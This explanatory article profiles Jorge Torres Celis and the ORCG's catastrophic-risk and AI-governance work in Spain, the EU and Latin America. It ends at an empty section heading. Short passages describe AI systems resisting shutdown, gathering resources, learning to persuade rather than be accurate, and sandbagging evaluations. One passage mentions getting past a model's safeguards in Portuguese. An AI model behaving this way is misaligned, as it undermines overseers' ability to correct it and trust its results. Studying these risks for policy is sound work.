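# Jorge Torres Celis on catastrophic risk and AI governance in Latin America and Spain

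## Who Jorge Torres Celis is and how ORCG works

Jorge Andrés Torres Celis is a Colombian geologist who joined the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG, in English the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks) as project coordinator in early 2023. ORCG is a small organisation that drafts policy proposals on advanced artificial intelligence, pandemics and food catastrophes and takes them to governments in Latin America and Spain. In its first months it was called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. Torres Celis has been the lead poster of most of its public writing in English, nearly all of which had several authors.

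ORCG's *Latin America and the Management of Global Catastrophic Risks* defines a global catastrophic risk (GCR) as one that could seriously harm human well-being worldwide, such as a major volcanic eruption, a pandemic or a nuclear war. Ordinary disaster planning assumes that help can come from outside the affected area. In a global catastrophe, neighbouring countries are affected too, and no country can protect all of humanity, so ORCG holds that every government needs plans for its own population.

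Most groups that work on these risks are based in English-speaking countries, with some in central and northern Europe. Latin America is nonetheless highly exposed, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Transforming risk management*. That text summarises one of ORCG's reports, which includes an interview with the foundation's executive director, so it is hardly an independent assessment.

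### His post and his share of the writing

Torres Celis earned his first degree at the National University of Colombia and a master's in earth sciences at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM). He came to ORCG with about five years of experience in geoscience and research management. His job was managerial: coordinating the team and making sure its projects met their objectives. Geology is also relevant to one of ORCG's subjects, very large eruptions that could darken the sky and ruin harvests.

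ORCG's review of 2024 and its funding appeals of November 2024 and April 2025 give Torres Celis no newer title. Other people directed ORCG. Jaime Sevilla, who also directs Epoch, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, still used the title of ORCG director on a personal website in May 2024. By the end of that year, ORCG was calling Juan Garcia "our director". Garcia is a researcher at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

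Torres Celis is easiest to find on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. His profile there, *JorgeTorresC*, listed 15 posts between March 2023 and December 2024. He was the lead poster of 12, which is weak evidence that he wrote them. Torres Celis, Ulloa and colleagues' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023* (2023), a review of ORCG's first year, has seven named authors, including Sevilla and García. His authorship is best supported for the 2023 report on food security in Argentina, which ORCG itself cites as "Torres et al."

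Jorge has written little under his own name about what he personally thinks. In comments, he answered practical questions from readers, such as how many presentations the team had given on the Argentine report (three). When a reader caught a mistake in ORCG's summary of a United States law on global catastrophic risks, he agreed and corrected it. He didn't say in these comments which risks he thinks matter most or why, so the arguments that follow belong to ORCG as a group.

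### From a Spanish website to a paid team

ORCG began as a side project during the COVID-19 pandemic. García, Sevilla and Ángela María Aristizábal wanted to publish reliable material in Spanish about GCRs and to help Spanish officials find gaps in how the state manages risk. They built a website with articles and a directory of Spanish-speaking experts. Then they interviewed the directors of six organisations in Spain's National Civil Protection System, which protects people and property in emergencies, and wrote a report on how the system identifies and ranks risks. The interviews were also a way to meet people, and they led to an agreement with Madrid City Hall to help improve the city's risk plans.

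The founders chose Spain partly for convenience, since all three spoke Spanish, two were Spanish and one lived there. They also thought that work outside the United Kingdom and the United States was neglected. ORCG compared countries systematically only later, when it had the staff to do so.

Before 2023, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales advertised for Spanish speakers to join the organisation and named Mexico, Colombia and Chile as the next places for programmes like the Spanish one. It was seeking a further $733,000 to cover 2023 and a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that takes in donations on behalf of a project. It found a sponsor, and later told donors that it operated as a project of Players Philanthropy Fund, a charitable trust in Maryland. But it raised far less money than it sought. The team that started work in February 2023 had enough for three months and decided to spend it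 on a single report about food.

That team had considerable policy experience but little in AI. Besides Torres Celis, it included anthropologist Mónica Ulloa Ruiz, food engineer Daniela Tiznado, and Roberto Tinoco, a lawyer with 11 years in the Colombian public sector who used the title "science diplomat". Guillem Bas, a Spanish specialist in international relations, joined as an intern with an interest in AI governance and went on to lead ORCG's AI policy work. Sevilla and García formed the board. The first two country reports on food and disease covered Argentina and Guatemala, neither of which was on the earlier list of three, which suggests the plan stayed flexible after work began.

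### The theory of change

At the end of its first year, ORCG published a theory of change, which sets out how its activities should lead to the results it wants. Its main aim is for governments to adopt policies that prevent or soften global catastrophes, and it expects to achieve this in five steps.

ORCG starts by putting a risk on an institution's agenda. It watches for moments when officials are open to a new topic, such as when they are revising a national plan, and raises the risk then. These moments pass, and an election or a reshuffle can remove the one official who cared. Early contacts can also produce interest without any commitment. Asked in 2023 whether Argentina's government had responded to the food report, Torres Celis replied that the general secretary of the national risk management system "has shown interest" in including the subject in future plans.

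Next, the officials have to understand the subject. Many have never heard of GCRs, and ORCG teaches them as a separate task, through workshops, presentations and infographics. An official can understand the subject and still rank nuclear winter below floods and earthquakes, which happen every few years and for which voters hold governments to account. It is also hard to know when this step has worked. Torres Celis could report that readers had downloaded the Argentine study 52 times in its two languages, a modest figure that measures only reach.

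The third step is formal policy, meaning a law, national risk plan or official strategy that includes the risk and some of ORCG's proposals. By the end of 2023, ORCG claimed progress of this kind in two places. It had written a chapter on extreme food catastrophes for a working manual behind Argentina's disaster plan, and it reported that legislators had taken up several of its proposals for the EU AI Act. A text can enter an official document without a budget or an office responsible for acting on it. Many groups also try to influence the same law, so a clause that matches ORCG's advice may have come from other sources.

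Governments then have to carry out the policy, and ORCG intends to follow up and push for compliance. This looks like the weakest step for an organization of its size. A disaster plan that runs to 2030 needs someone still checking on it in 2028, but ORCG's initial budget ran only until spring 2023.

The last step is transfer, in which measures established in one country inspire others to adopt similar ones. This is in some tension with ORCG's main argument for working country by country, which is that generic recommendations can be useless or even harmful because institutions and resources differ. The more a plan's success depends on being made for Argentina, the less of it another country can simply copy. The easiest part to adopt is probably the idea that a government should have such a plan at all.

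ORCG also does research, partly for its own sake and partly to draw scientists in the region into the field. Publishing in academic journals also makes officials more willing to listen. By its own count, ORCG produced four reports and four academic articles in its first nine months, and three of the articles were accepted. To decide where to work, it scores countries in decision matrices, consults experts and looks for signs of political will in meetings with officials.

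### Why a regional body, and the doubt about bottlenecks

ORCG gives three reasons why a specialist organisation in the region should do this work. First, proposals have to fit each country's institutions, which take dedicated study to understand. Second, proposals have to be presented in a way that suits their audience, which depends on knowing what that audience wants as much as on speaking Spanish. Third, officials listen to people they trust, so a lasting network of contacts is useful. ORCG dealt with the OECD, Spain's AI supervisor AESIA and Mexico's social security institute IMSS, among other bodies, in 2024, which is at least some evidence of its reach.

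These rest on an argument about neglect. If few organisations work on GCRs in Latin America and Spain, the easy opportunities are still there, and one more organisation should achieve more than it would in London or Washington. ORCG puts the potential audience at 20 countries and about 680 million people, and calls their common language an excellent opportunity. That figure overstates how many people share the language, because nearly a third of them are Brazilians, who speak Portuguese. ORCG says it includes Brazil because of its size and its closeness to its neighbours.

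Neglected work is not always worth doing, since people also neglect things that matter little. A commenter made a similar point on Manifund, a website where projects apply for money and donors discuss them in public. Writing to "Jorge and the rest of the Riesgos Catastróficos Globales team", the commenter praised the senior staff, found the projects reasonable and could easily imagine them changing policy in the target countries. But the commenter also asked how much the risk of catastrophe would fall if a project turned out better than it would 95 times in 100, and did not feel that the projects addressed the most important bottlenecks in fields such as AI and biology. The commenter suggested that ORCG's real value might lie in training junior staff and building a Spanish-speaking community around these risks.

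Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had a budget to distribute on Manifund, commented more favorably there. Sempere called ORCG's direct work "somewhat valuable", expected it to strengthen the effective altruism community in Spain and Latin America, and was not persuaded in the end that it fell below the bar for funding. This endorsement rests about as much on community building as on policy.

ORCG's best answer to the doubt is that some places in the region have unusual leverage. Its theory of change points out that Spain held the presidency of the Council of the European Union during the final negotiations on the AI Act, that Central and South America are among the likeliest sources of new infectious diseases, and that Argentina and Uruguay might still be able to feed themselves and others after a nuclear war. The strength of this argument depends on the risk. For food, the advantage is physical,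 since a country with surplus grain in a sunless year is valuable whoever designs its response plan, and food was not one of the two fields the commenter named. Location also matters for disease, because an outbreak that health workers catch early where it starts may never spread elsewhere. The argument is weakest for AI, because companies in the United States and China build the leading models, and a group in Madrid or Bogotá can influence them mainly through European rules. AI is also the only line of work for which ORCG later found steady funding.

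### Funding, and where the record stops

Two grants from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, show that donors wanted ORCG to work on AI. One, of $110,000, supported AI policy research and "science diplomacy" in the European Union and Latin America. The other, of $212,510 over two years, went to AI Risk Explorer, a website of curated information on AI risk scenarios that Open Philanthropy hoped would improve policy decisions. Good Ventures' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* (2024) dates that award to October 2024. Longview Philanthropy, another funder, supported ORCG's part in drafting the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the AI Act. ORCG had spent its first three months of paid work on a report on nuclear winter, but by December 2024 it had money for its AI work through 2025 and said that a lack of funds put its other areas in jeopardy.

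ORCG had argued this publicly a month earlier, in an appeal of November 2024. It welcomed the boom in funding for AI safety but warned that the boom "risks overshadowing other equally important areas", and said most of its planned work on pandemics, food and general risk management would probably not go ahead in 2025 without new donors. The six projects on offer added up to $280,000 in their cheapest versions and $435,000 in their fullest. ORCG's own accounts are at most suggestive evidence that AI is crowding out other risks. Donors may have moved money from pandemics to AI, but the accounts fit equally well if the AI money was new and the other areas had never had donors. ORCG offered no figures for the wider field that could show which happened. It also assumed that the other areas are "equally important", which a donor who puts AI first would dispute.

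On 30 April 2025 Torres Celis posted a more urgent appeal, an emergency call in which ORCG said it might have to drop everything outside AI and asked for at least $55,000 within a month. The sum was more a test of demand than a budget, since even the cheapest versions of the three projects in the call would together cost $148,000. ORCG now presented the other risks as partly a consequence of AI, because fast progress in AI could raise tension between states, weaken nuclear deterrence and speed up the design of biological weapons. This is a shrewder pitch to donors who already care about AI, because it no longer requires them to rank the risks differently.

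The call drew no comments on the forum, and ORCG has not reported there whether it received the money. In August 2026 the call was still the newest ORCG post on the profile of *Roberto Tinoco*, one of its six authors. Another author, *Guillem Bas*, was still listed on his profile as AI policy lead at ORCG in May 2026, but this is weak evidence that he still worked there, since people forget to update profiles. The two-year grant for AI Risk Explorer would have run until about October 2026, so some of the AI work may well have continued. The public record on Torres Celis ends with the emergency call, and it is unclear whether he still worked for ORCG in 2026.

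## Proposals for regulating AI in Spain and the European Union

ORCG began its AI policy work in Spain in spring 2023, when the country was about to gain unusual influence over the EU AI Act. Spain was preparing to host the Act's first regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which companies and authorities test how rules work before they apply in full. Spain would also hold the presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, from July to December.

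In *Proposals for the AI regulatory sandbox in Spain*, an article from that spring, ORCG attributed the choice of Spain mainly to the Spanish authorities' enthusiasm. The authorities planned to spend about €4.3 million on a trial of roughly three years, and Spain was the first member state to create an agency, AESIA, to supervise the Act.

ORCG also counted on European rules spreading. Companies that want to sell in Europe have to comply with EU law, and many find it easier to offer the same product everywhere, which researchers call the Brussels effect. This made a modest national trial look important, because Spanish practice could become European practice and then influence other countries. Either step could fail, though. The sandbox gave an important place to small and medium-sized firms, while the most advanced models came from large American companies. Toni Lorente of The Future Society,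 a non-profit that works on AI governance, told ORCG that the trial's lessons might not apply to general-purpose systems if the organisers excluded them.

### How ORCG sorted the risks

ORCG set out its advice in *Gestión de riesgos de la inteligencia artificial en España* (2023), a report dated June 2023. Bas is listed first among its six authors and Torres Celis fourth. In July, Torres Celis was the lead poster of two summary graphics, *Infographics report risk management of Artificial Intelligence in Spain* (2023).

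The report separates adversarial risks, in which an identifiable agent causes the harm, from structural ones. The agent may be a government, a criminal or terrorist group, or an AI system that pursues goals its developers never intended. ORCG expected such agents to do harm through cyberattacks, technologies that confer a military or economic advantage, and the manipulation of people. One of its examples is private-sector researchers whose model generated 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours.

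The claim that an AI system could itself cause harm needs more argument, and ORCG describes three ways it could happen. First, developers may specify a goal badly, so that a system trained to make money on the stock market learns to manipulate the market. Second, a system may learn a goal that only looks right during training. For example, a model rewarded for answers that people believe are correct may learn to be convincing instead of accurate. Third, almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, which would make the other failures harder to correct. ORCG supports this last point with an OpenAI experiment in which simulated teams playing hide-and-seek learned to seize blocks and ramps without being directly rewarded for it. This is weak evidence for such a broad claim, since the blocks helped the teams win and ORCG itself calls the case harmless.

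Structural risks come from the spread of AI through society, even when nobody misuses it. ORCG lists five:

- Job losses: it cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could expose about 300 million jobs to automation.
- Economic inequality: companies with the most data build the best systems, which then attract more users and more data.
- Amplified bias: a court or lender may rely on a system that is less accurate for some groups.
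- Epistemic insecurity: people find it harder to tell true information from false.
- Automated critical decisions: ORCG recalls a false missile alarm in the Soviet Union in 1983, when a human supervisor waited for more evidence and probably prevented a launch.

ORCG does much less about structural risks than its catalogue suggests. None of its nine proposals directly addresses unemployment or the concentration of wealth. The closest is an exercise in which experts assume that one of these harms has already happened and work backwards to find how it could have happened. Most of the proposals suit the narrower problem of keeping a few very capable models under control.

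### The nine proposals

ORCG named Spanish bodies for seven of its nine proposals. In the table, a frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, and a foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks.

| Proposal | What ORCG wanted | Bodies it named |
|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Closer supervision of models above a set amount of training compute | AESIA; Barcelona Supercomputing Center; AMETIC, an industry association; SEDIA, the state secretariat for digitalisation and AI |
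| Audits | Outside audits of frontier models and stronger internal checks elsewhere | AESIA; ENAC, the accreditation body; OdiseIA, an association of companies and universities; AI4People, a European forum |
| Red teaming | Networks of independent experts who look for flaws and rehearse responses | AESIA; INCIBE, the cybersecurity institute; the Joint Cyberspace Command; ministries |
| Risk management | Clearer standards for finding and reducing risks | AESIA |
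| Incident and risk databases | Shared lessons from failures and foreseeable dangers | AESIA; INCIBE |
| Provider liability | Continued responsibility for the original developer | AESIA |
| Withdrawal plans | A plan for inspecting AI products and removing harmful ones | SEDIA |
| Foundation models | Explicit coverage in the Act | None |
| Military AI | Guidelines for applying humanitarian law | None |

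#### Compute thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). ORCG favoured this measure because it predicts capability fairly well and authorities can check it. Large computing centres are also hard to hide because they take up space and draw a lot of power. ORCG asked authorities to search the planned European register of AI systems for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers would register these models at least three months before selling them in Europe and, in the longer term, report large training runs before starting them. According to ORCG, only GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had passed the threshold.

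ORCG put the peak speed of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's MareNostrum 5 at 314 petaflops, or 3.14 × 10^17 operations per second. At that speed, 10^25 operations would take about 369 days. Training runs do not reach peak speed, however. Bas, in *Operationalising the definition of highly capable AI*, put normal use at 30% to 40% of the maximum, at which the run would take between two and a half and three and a half years.

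But those speeds are for the high-precision arithmetic that scientific work needs. AI training can use lower precision, at which the same chips run much faster. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) listed JUPITER, a German supercomputer then under construction, at about 10^18 operations per second in sustained use and 9 × 10^19 at 8-bit precision. At the higher speed, 10^25 operations would take about 31 hours in theory. A regulator therefore has to count operations rather than days on a machine, because the number of operations per day depends on the precision.

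In 2023, no model trained in Spain would have reached the threshold. ORCG acknowledged that Europe had no training runs comparable to those in the United States or China, and treated Spain as a place to practise monitoring. It also wanted governments to track imports of advanced chips and to deny large allocations on public supercomputers to AI projects with poor risk management.

#### Outside audits and red teaming

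ORCG wanted independent auditors to examine every frontier model before sale and once a year afterwards. They would look at how the company governs itself, what the model can do, and how customers use it. Their priority would be the model, which they would test for the ability to copy itself, acquire resources or resist being switched off. They would run these tests on the company's own systems to reduce the risk of leaks. Specialist private firms would carry out the audits and report to AESIA, and ENAC could coordinate them.

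Developers would pay for the outside audits. This is reasonable for companies that can afford to train frontier models, but it brings back some of the conflict of interest the audits are meant to remove, since an auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient. ORCG named Deloitte and PwC as the obvious firms to involve early on. It also wanted more funding for non-profit auditors, which it thought were freer to develop new tests. For most other high-risk systems, it considered internal checks sufficient if a separate team did them and reported to the board.

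Red teaming is a structured attempt to find a system's flaws by acting as an attacker would. ORCG proposed that INCIBE recruit a paid network of specialists in fields such as chemistry, law and cybersecurity. Members would take a psychometric test and sign confidentiality agreements. The Joint Cyberspace Command would lead exercises on critical infrastructure, including simulated attacks on power stations. The European Central Bank had already provided a European model in 2018, when it adopted a common framework for testing banks' defences.

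#### Learning from failures

The draft Act required providers of high-risk systems to identify "known and foreseeable" risks but did not say how hard they had to look, so a careless developer could plead ignorance. ORCG wanted the Spanish trial to concentrate on this gap and favoured a legal standard that treats a company as knowing whatever a reasonable effort would have revealed.

It proposed two databases to spread what companies learned. One would collect the serious incidents that providers had to report anyway, and the other would collect dangers that auditors and red teams had found before anyone was harmed. Authorities would remove company names and publish yearly reports on the patterns. Anonymity should encourage honest reporting, but it also prevents customers from seeing which products fail most often. The second database seems more valuable because it does not depend on an accident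 happening first.

#### Liability and withdrawal

Under the draft Act, a company that substantially modified an AI system became its legal provider, and the original developer stopped being one. ORCG objected that developers would then have little reason to make their models hard to misuse. It wanted developers to stay liable whenever someone changed a system's purpose or put it to an unacceptably risky use, even if the instructions prohibited it. The liability would also cover copies that leaked because of poor security.

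This is among the report's most demanding ideas, and it is hardest on developers who publish their models for anyone to download, since they cannot control what happens to the models afterward. ORCG addressed that problem later in 2023. In *RCG Position Paper*, Bas (2023) argued that developers of frontier models should have the same duties whether or not they publish them, but was willing to exempt smaller open-source models because outside researchers benefit from them.

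The draft Act also let authorities order a dangerous system off the market without explaining how. ORCG asked SEDIA for a withdrawal plan modelled on the one for telecommunications equipment, with inspections of working systems and their documents, and temporary withdrawals for laboratory tests. Developers that offer a model through an online connection would reserve the right to cut off service. That can work for a model on the developer's own computers but not for one that thousands of people have already downloaded, which is a good argument for ORCG's insistence on testing before release.

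The last two proposals concern what the law covers. The Commission's original draft classified AI systems by their use. This suits a tool for screening job applicants better than a model that can do many things, so ORCG wanted the text to name foundation models. Because the Act excludes military systems, ORCG could ask only for guidelines on these and for continued efforts to ban lethal autonomous weapons.

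### ORCG's claim of influence on the Act

The final Act resembles the advice in ORCG's 2023 report in several places. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP, which classifies it as a systemic risk. Providers of such models have to evaluate them, test them against attack, report incidents and protect them from intruders, according to *The European Union AI Act*, an analysis by the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel. The main difference is that the Act has providers evaluate their own models, whereas ORCG wanted independent auditors to do it.

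ORCG's claim that legislators took up its proposals comes from its theory of change, *Teoría de Cambio del Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales*. *Retrospective of our contribution to the EU AI Act*, an ORCG note from early 2024, says only that ORCG contributed information towards a formula that ties duties to criteria such as training compute. The note names no amendment, legislator or meeting. It lists three papers, one of which came out in a journal on 5 January 2024, about four weeks after the negotiators reached their deal, though ORCG may have circulated a draft earlier.

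The 1e25 figure is the most striking match. ORCG's spring article proposed a compute measure without a number. The number appears in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management in Spain* (2023), the English edition of the report, which has June on its cover and lacks the prologue that ORCG added to the Spanish edition in September. However, the available English copy dates from April 2024, so ORCG could have edited it after June. The figure was probably in the report from the start, but even if ORCG added it in September, that was before the December deal.

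By October, though, Bas was suggesting an initial threshold of 1e24, ten times lower, in ORCG's position paper for negotiators. He repeated that figure in his later note on definitions and advised against fixing any threshold in the law. The legislators wrote 1e25 into the law. Of the nine models Bas listed above 1e24, only GPT-4 exceeded 1e25. The Act's best-known provision therefore matches advice that ORCG had already dropped. The Act is closer to Bas's later advice in letting the Commission change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

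ORCG was also one of many groups in this debate. In October 2023 the Spanish presidency proposed three tiers of rules, with basic transparency for all foundation models and more duties for "very capable" ones, according to European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) listed the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute among the groups that wanted such rules, and noted that several groups favoured tiers. Google (2023), by contrast, told negotiators that compute thresholds were unsuitable. France, Germany and Italy were still withholding support for Spain's approach around the start of December, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*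 ranks the regulation of these models among the most heavily lobbied issues in the negotiations.

The best sign that ORCG had access is the September prologue by Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish member of the European Parliament. He called the report an excellent step, but his priority was equal access to education about AI, and he did not mention compute. ORCG may well have given useful information to people in the negotiations, but there is no public evidence that it changed the text of the Act. The case for ORCG's choice of Spain looks stronger, since the Spanish presidency did push for the kind of rules ORCG wanted.

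### From the law to its application

ORCG's next work on AI was a more technical paper, *The EU AI Act* (Bas, Salinas and colleagues, 2024), published in the journal of the Ibero-American AI society IBERAMIA. It examined whether the European Parliament's draft duties for providers of foundation models were appropriate, sufficient and durable, and found them generally adequate but too vague in some areas and incomplete in others. ORCG later judged that the final Act had improved on many of these points.

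ORCG then took part in several working groups on the Code of Practice, which explains how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the drafters' deadline as 2 May 2025, and the Commission published the finished code that July. ORCG's review of 2024 does not attribute any passage of the code to the organisation, so its effect on the code is as hard to trace as its effect on the Act.

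*Compute for Good* is the most distinctive of the later papers because it argues against a popular policy, opening Europe's public supercomputers to AI companies. European leaders supported the idea and had earmarked about €2.1 billion for AI out of a supercomputing budget of roughly €7 billion. Bas and Acelas doubted that this would produce European frontier models. The American company xAI had reportedly already built a cluster about four times as fast as Europe's planned JUPITER supercomputer. The access category for AI projects covered at most 20% of the time on suitable machines, and Europe's leading AI companies already had private suppliers.

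They proposed four better uses for the machines. Europe could support applications in neglected areas such as healthcare and climate adaptation, and lower the minimum project size so that more safety researchers could apply. The EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, could have its own computing time for testing frontier models. These efforts would also serve as a pilot for a possible "CERN for AI", a shared laboratory modelled on the European physics centre. The plan for the AI Office usefully complements the audits ORCG proposed in 2023, since regulators who can run their own tests depend less on auditors paid by the developers.

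ORCG also kept working on how to classify risks. Its team reviewed 36 studies and concluded that researchers should pay more attention to emerging risks, connect present harms with future ones, and trace how an AI catastrophe might unfold. The AI Risk Explorer website is the closest ORCG could come on its own to the 2023 risk database, though it cannot require companies to report what they find.

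### The rules in late 2026

The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would postpone the duties for high-risk systems, among other changes. AESIA has published practical guides developed from the sandbox, including one on risk management, which ORCG had wanted the sandbox to focus on. AESIA describes that guide as not legally binding and planned to update it once the omnibus was approved. The overlap with ORCG's advice is weak evidence of influence, because the Act required risk management in any case.

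Spain, which hosted the Act's first trial, also needs its own law on supervision and penalties. According to the consultancy Management Solutions (2026), the period for amendments to the bill ended on 30 June 2026, and parliament had still not adopted it three years after ORCG's report.

The compute threshold has become outdated in the way Bas expected. He estimated that better algorithms halve the compute a language model needs for a given performance every 5 to 13 months. If that pace held from June 2023 to December 2026, developers could match the performance of a 1e25 FLOP model with 9 to 340 times less compute, so a model well below the threshold could now do what only the largest could do in 2023. Users can also make a model more capable after training by giving it better tools. Some narrow systems, such as those for designing molecules, can be dangerous with far less compute.

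A model that the threshold misses is not necessarily dangerous. Bas argued that regulators should gradually worry less about older levels of capability as they come to understand them, and a model equal to GPT-4 is no longer at the frontier. The threshold may also cover too many models, since Bruegel expected it to eventually include all new large ones. It remains a simple way to decide which developers should answer questions first, but it measures danger poorly.

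The Commission has looked for better measures. Sevilla co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* with Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Another study in the same series, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining results from several tests into one measure of capability. In 2023, Bas had advised against relying on such tests because models soon reach the top scores and developers can train them to underperform on purpose.

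Besides classifying models by compute, the Act lets the Commission place a model in the systemic-risk category by its own decision or after a warning from a scientific panel, according to the text of Article 51 published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This power matters most for small models with dangerous abilities, but officials can use it only if someone has noticed those abilities. ORCG's proposals for outside audits and a shared database of risks would help people notice them.

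## AI governance in Latin America and at the United Nations

In 2023, Spain chaired talks on a law that binds the largest AI companies. No Latin American government has had a similar opportunity. In a 2024 article, *On the global importance of Latin America in AI governance*, ORCG argued that the region could still become important for five reasons: it might attract companies that provide computing power, draw on its diplomatic tradition, see society-wide risks emerge, supply technical talent and pass influential regulation. By 2026, some of these reasons had held up much better than others.

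### Computing power, talent and exposure to risk

The argument for focusing on computing power is that a government can inspect a data centre on its own soil but has little hold over one abroad. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins mapped where the big cloud companies keep their AI chips, reasoning that states hosting these chips are better placed to impose their rules. ORCG gave Uruguay as an example of a possible host. Its report *Latin America and Global Catastrophic Risks*, written shortly before the EU adopted the AI Act, noted that Microsoft and Google had invested there in 2023 and said the country could become a relevant player in AI development.

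Latin America and the Caribbean hold 4.8% of the world's data centre infrastructure, compared with 38.5% in the United States, according to United Nations Development Programme figures in Diario Digital's *América Latina y el Caribe solo alberga 4,8 % de infraestructura* (2025). The article also includes a forecast that the regional market will grow from $5–6 billion in 2023 to about $10 billion in 2029, but the region's share could still fall if other regions build faster. The World Economic Forum (2025) hoped that clean energy would attract data centres to the region. Even if it does, a foreign company's data centre that only runs finished models would give the host country more influence over water and electricity use than over how developers train those models.

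Latin America is doing better on talent, though much of it leaves and institutions elsewhere get most of the benefit. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a 2026 survey by a Brazilian researcher, describes the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, a community of a couple of hundred people. Its members rebuild recent safety papers in code and publish their own work, and it offers a six-month scholarship with a mentor and stipend. But two of the region's best-known training programmes, Condor Camp and a fellowship in Mexico City, have closed, and the author found no university laboratory working on technical AI safety. A reader who had looked at the options for young people in Chile commented that most of the best opportunities were in the United States, China, the United Kingdom or the EU.

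Exposure to society-wide risks is an odd item on ORCG's list because it gives the region a reason to want good governance but no power to bring it about. It is also the item with the most evidence. Safety training works less well in languages with little training data, and fixes made in English often fail to carry over to other languages. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil built MiJaBench, a test in English and Portuguese that tries to get models to give harmful answers about different minority groups. They found that how often a model refuses can vary sharply with the group the request targets.

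Such failures are far less serious than a global catastrophe, but the survey's author argues that they could lead to one if attackers found a way past a model's safeguards in Portuguese and then used it elsewhere. This is plausible, and the region can test models in Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages better than others can, because the work takes people who speak them. Nobody had yet built a Spanish test on MiJaBench's scale.

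### What ORCG advised governments to do

The AI chapter of the Latin America report starts from the fact that Brazil, Chile, Argentina, Colombia and Peru had the best AI governance in the region, according to the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index, but had not put AI in their national risk management plans. ORCG contrasted this with Costa Rica, where the government declared an emergency after a cyberattack hit thirty public institutions in 2022, and the national emergency commission then had to write a general plan for cyberattacks. ORCG wanted governments to plan before an attack. Torres Celis is the fifth of the report's seven authors, and the first three contributed equally, so the chapter is weak evidence of his own views on AI.

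ORCG made three recommendations:

- **Plans and laws.** Every country should have a national AI strategy or plan as well as legislation, and both should address risk. One public body should work mainly on AI, and its risk assessments should feed into the national process for identifying disasters. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics could serve as a starting point.
- **Monitoring.** Governments should watch how AI spreads, beginning with public services and critical infrastructure. A hospital system that uses AI to shorten waiting lists needs continual checks for discrimination, and an electricity grid that relies on AI has to withstand cyberattacks. Market authorities should inspect commercial products and make providers fix or withdraw dangerous ones.
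- **International forums.** Countries should take an active part in AI work at the OECD, the G20, the UN and similar bodies, so that they help write the rules instead of having rules imposed on them.

The chapter's advice is more modest than ORCG's advice to Spain. It includes no compute threshold or annual outside audit of frontier models, which makes sense for countries that import nearly all their advanced AI. It does more about structural harms, since ORCG wanted governments to track how automation affects unemployment and inequality. Inspection is the difficult part, because an authority that can order a product off the market still needs people who can tell whether it is dangerous. ORCG did not estimate how many of these people a country would need or what they would cost.

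### Laws on the European model

ORCG reviewed the region's AI legislation in a 2024 note, *Progress in the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Latin America*. It found that legislators tended to take a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the harm a system could do, and to borrow heavily from abroad. It expected problems in putting that approach into practice and in creating institutions strong enough to enforce it.

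Both trends were even clearer by 2026. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety* reports that bills in Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Colombia and the law in Peru all cite the EU regulation as their reference. Peru went furthest, with a 2025 regulation that brought the region's first binding general rules on AI into force. The Chilean and Mexican bills share the European pattern of risk tiers, banned uses, transparency and protection of fundamental rights. Legislators from Mexico's governing party, Morena, built the Mexican bill around a "traffic light" of risks.

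Brazil's bill, PL 2338, is the most developed. Its drafters held a dozen public hearings and added provisions on general-purpose models, systemic risk and the reporting of serious incidents. They also included a ban on autonomous weapons. When the survey came out, the lower house had not yet voted on the bill.

None of these texts sets a compute threshold, covers loss of control of an AI system or establishes a working AI safety institute. Legislators copied the European rules on how people use AI but mostly left out those on the most capable models, the part ORCG had worked on in Europe. The omission is easy to defend, because a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would bind no local developer in a country where nobody trains such models, and a foreign developer could keep its product out of a small market. But Brazil is a large market, and a duty to report serious incidents would be useful there wherever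 the developer trained the model.

ORCG's concern about enforcement remains justified. In the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, Andrea Saffie, an officer of its Latin American forum, warns that extensive duties modelled on the EU's could amount to over-regulation and hinder innovation. Critics there also doubt that Latin American states have the resources to apply such rules. Brookings' *Smart AI regulation strategies for Latin American policymakers* describes progress through early 2025 as slow but cites the lack of old rules to replace as an advantage.

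Brazil has said it will create an AI safety institute focused on environmental applications. Two Brazilian think tanks, CEBRI and ITS-Rio, proposed a broader institute to advise Brazil, which mostly uses models developed by others. Either could become the kind of specialised body ORCG recommended, but neither existed when the survey came out.

Pomares (2025), in *AI Governance in Latin America*, asked whether the region would produce a new Brussels effect or a distinct approach. So far it looks much more like the Brussels effect. ORCG hoped for influential regulation, but almost the opposite has happened, with European law influencing Latin America.

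### Autonomous weapons and the diplomatic tradition

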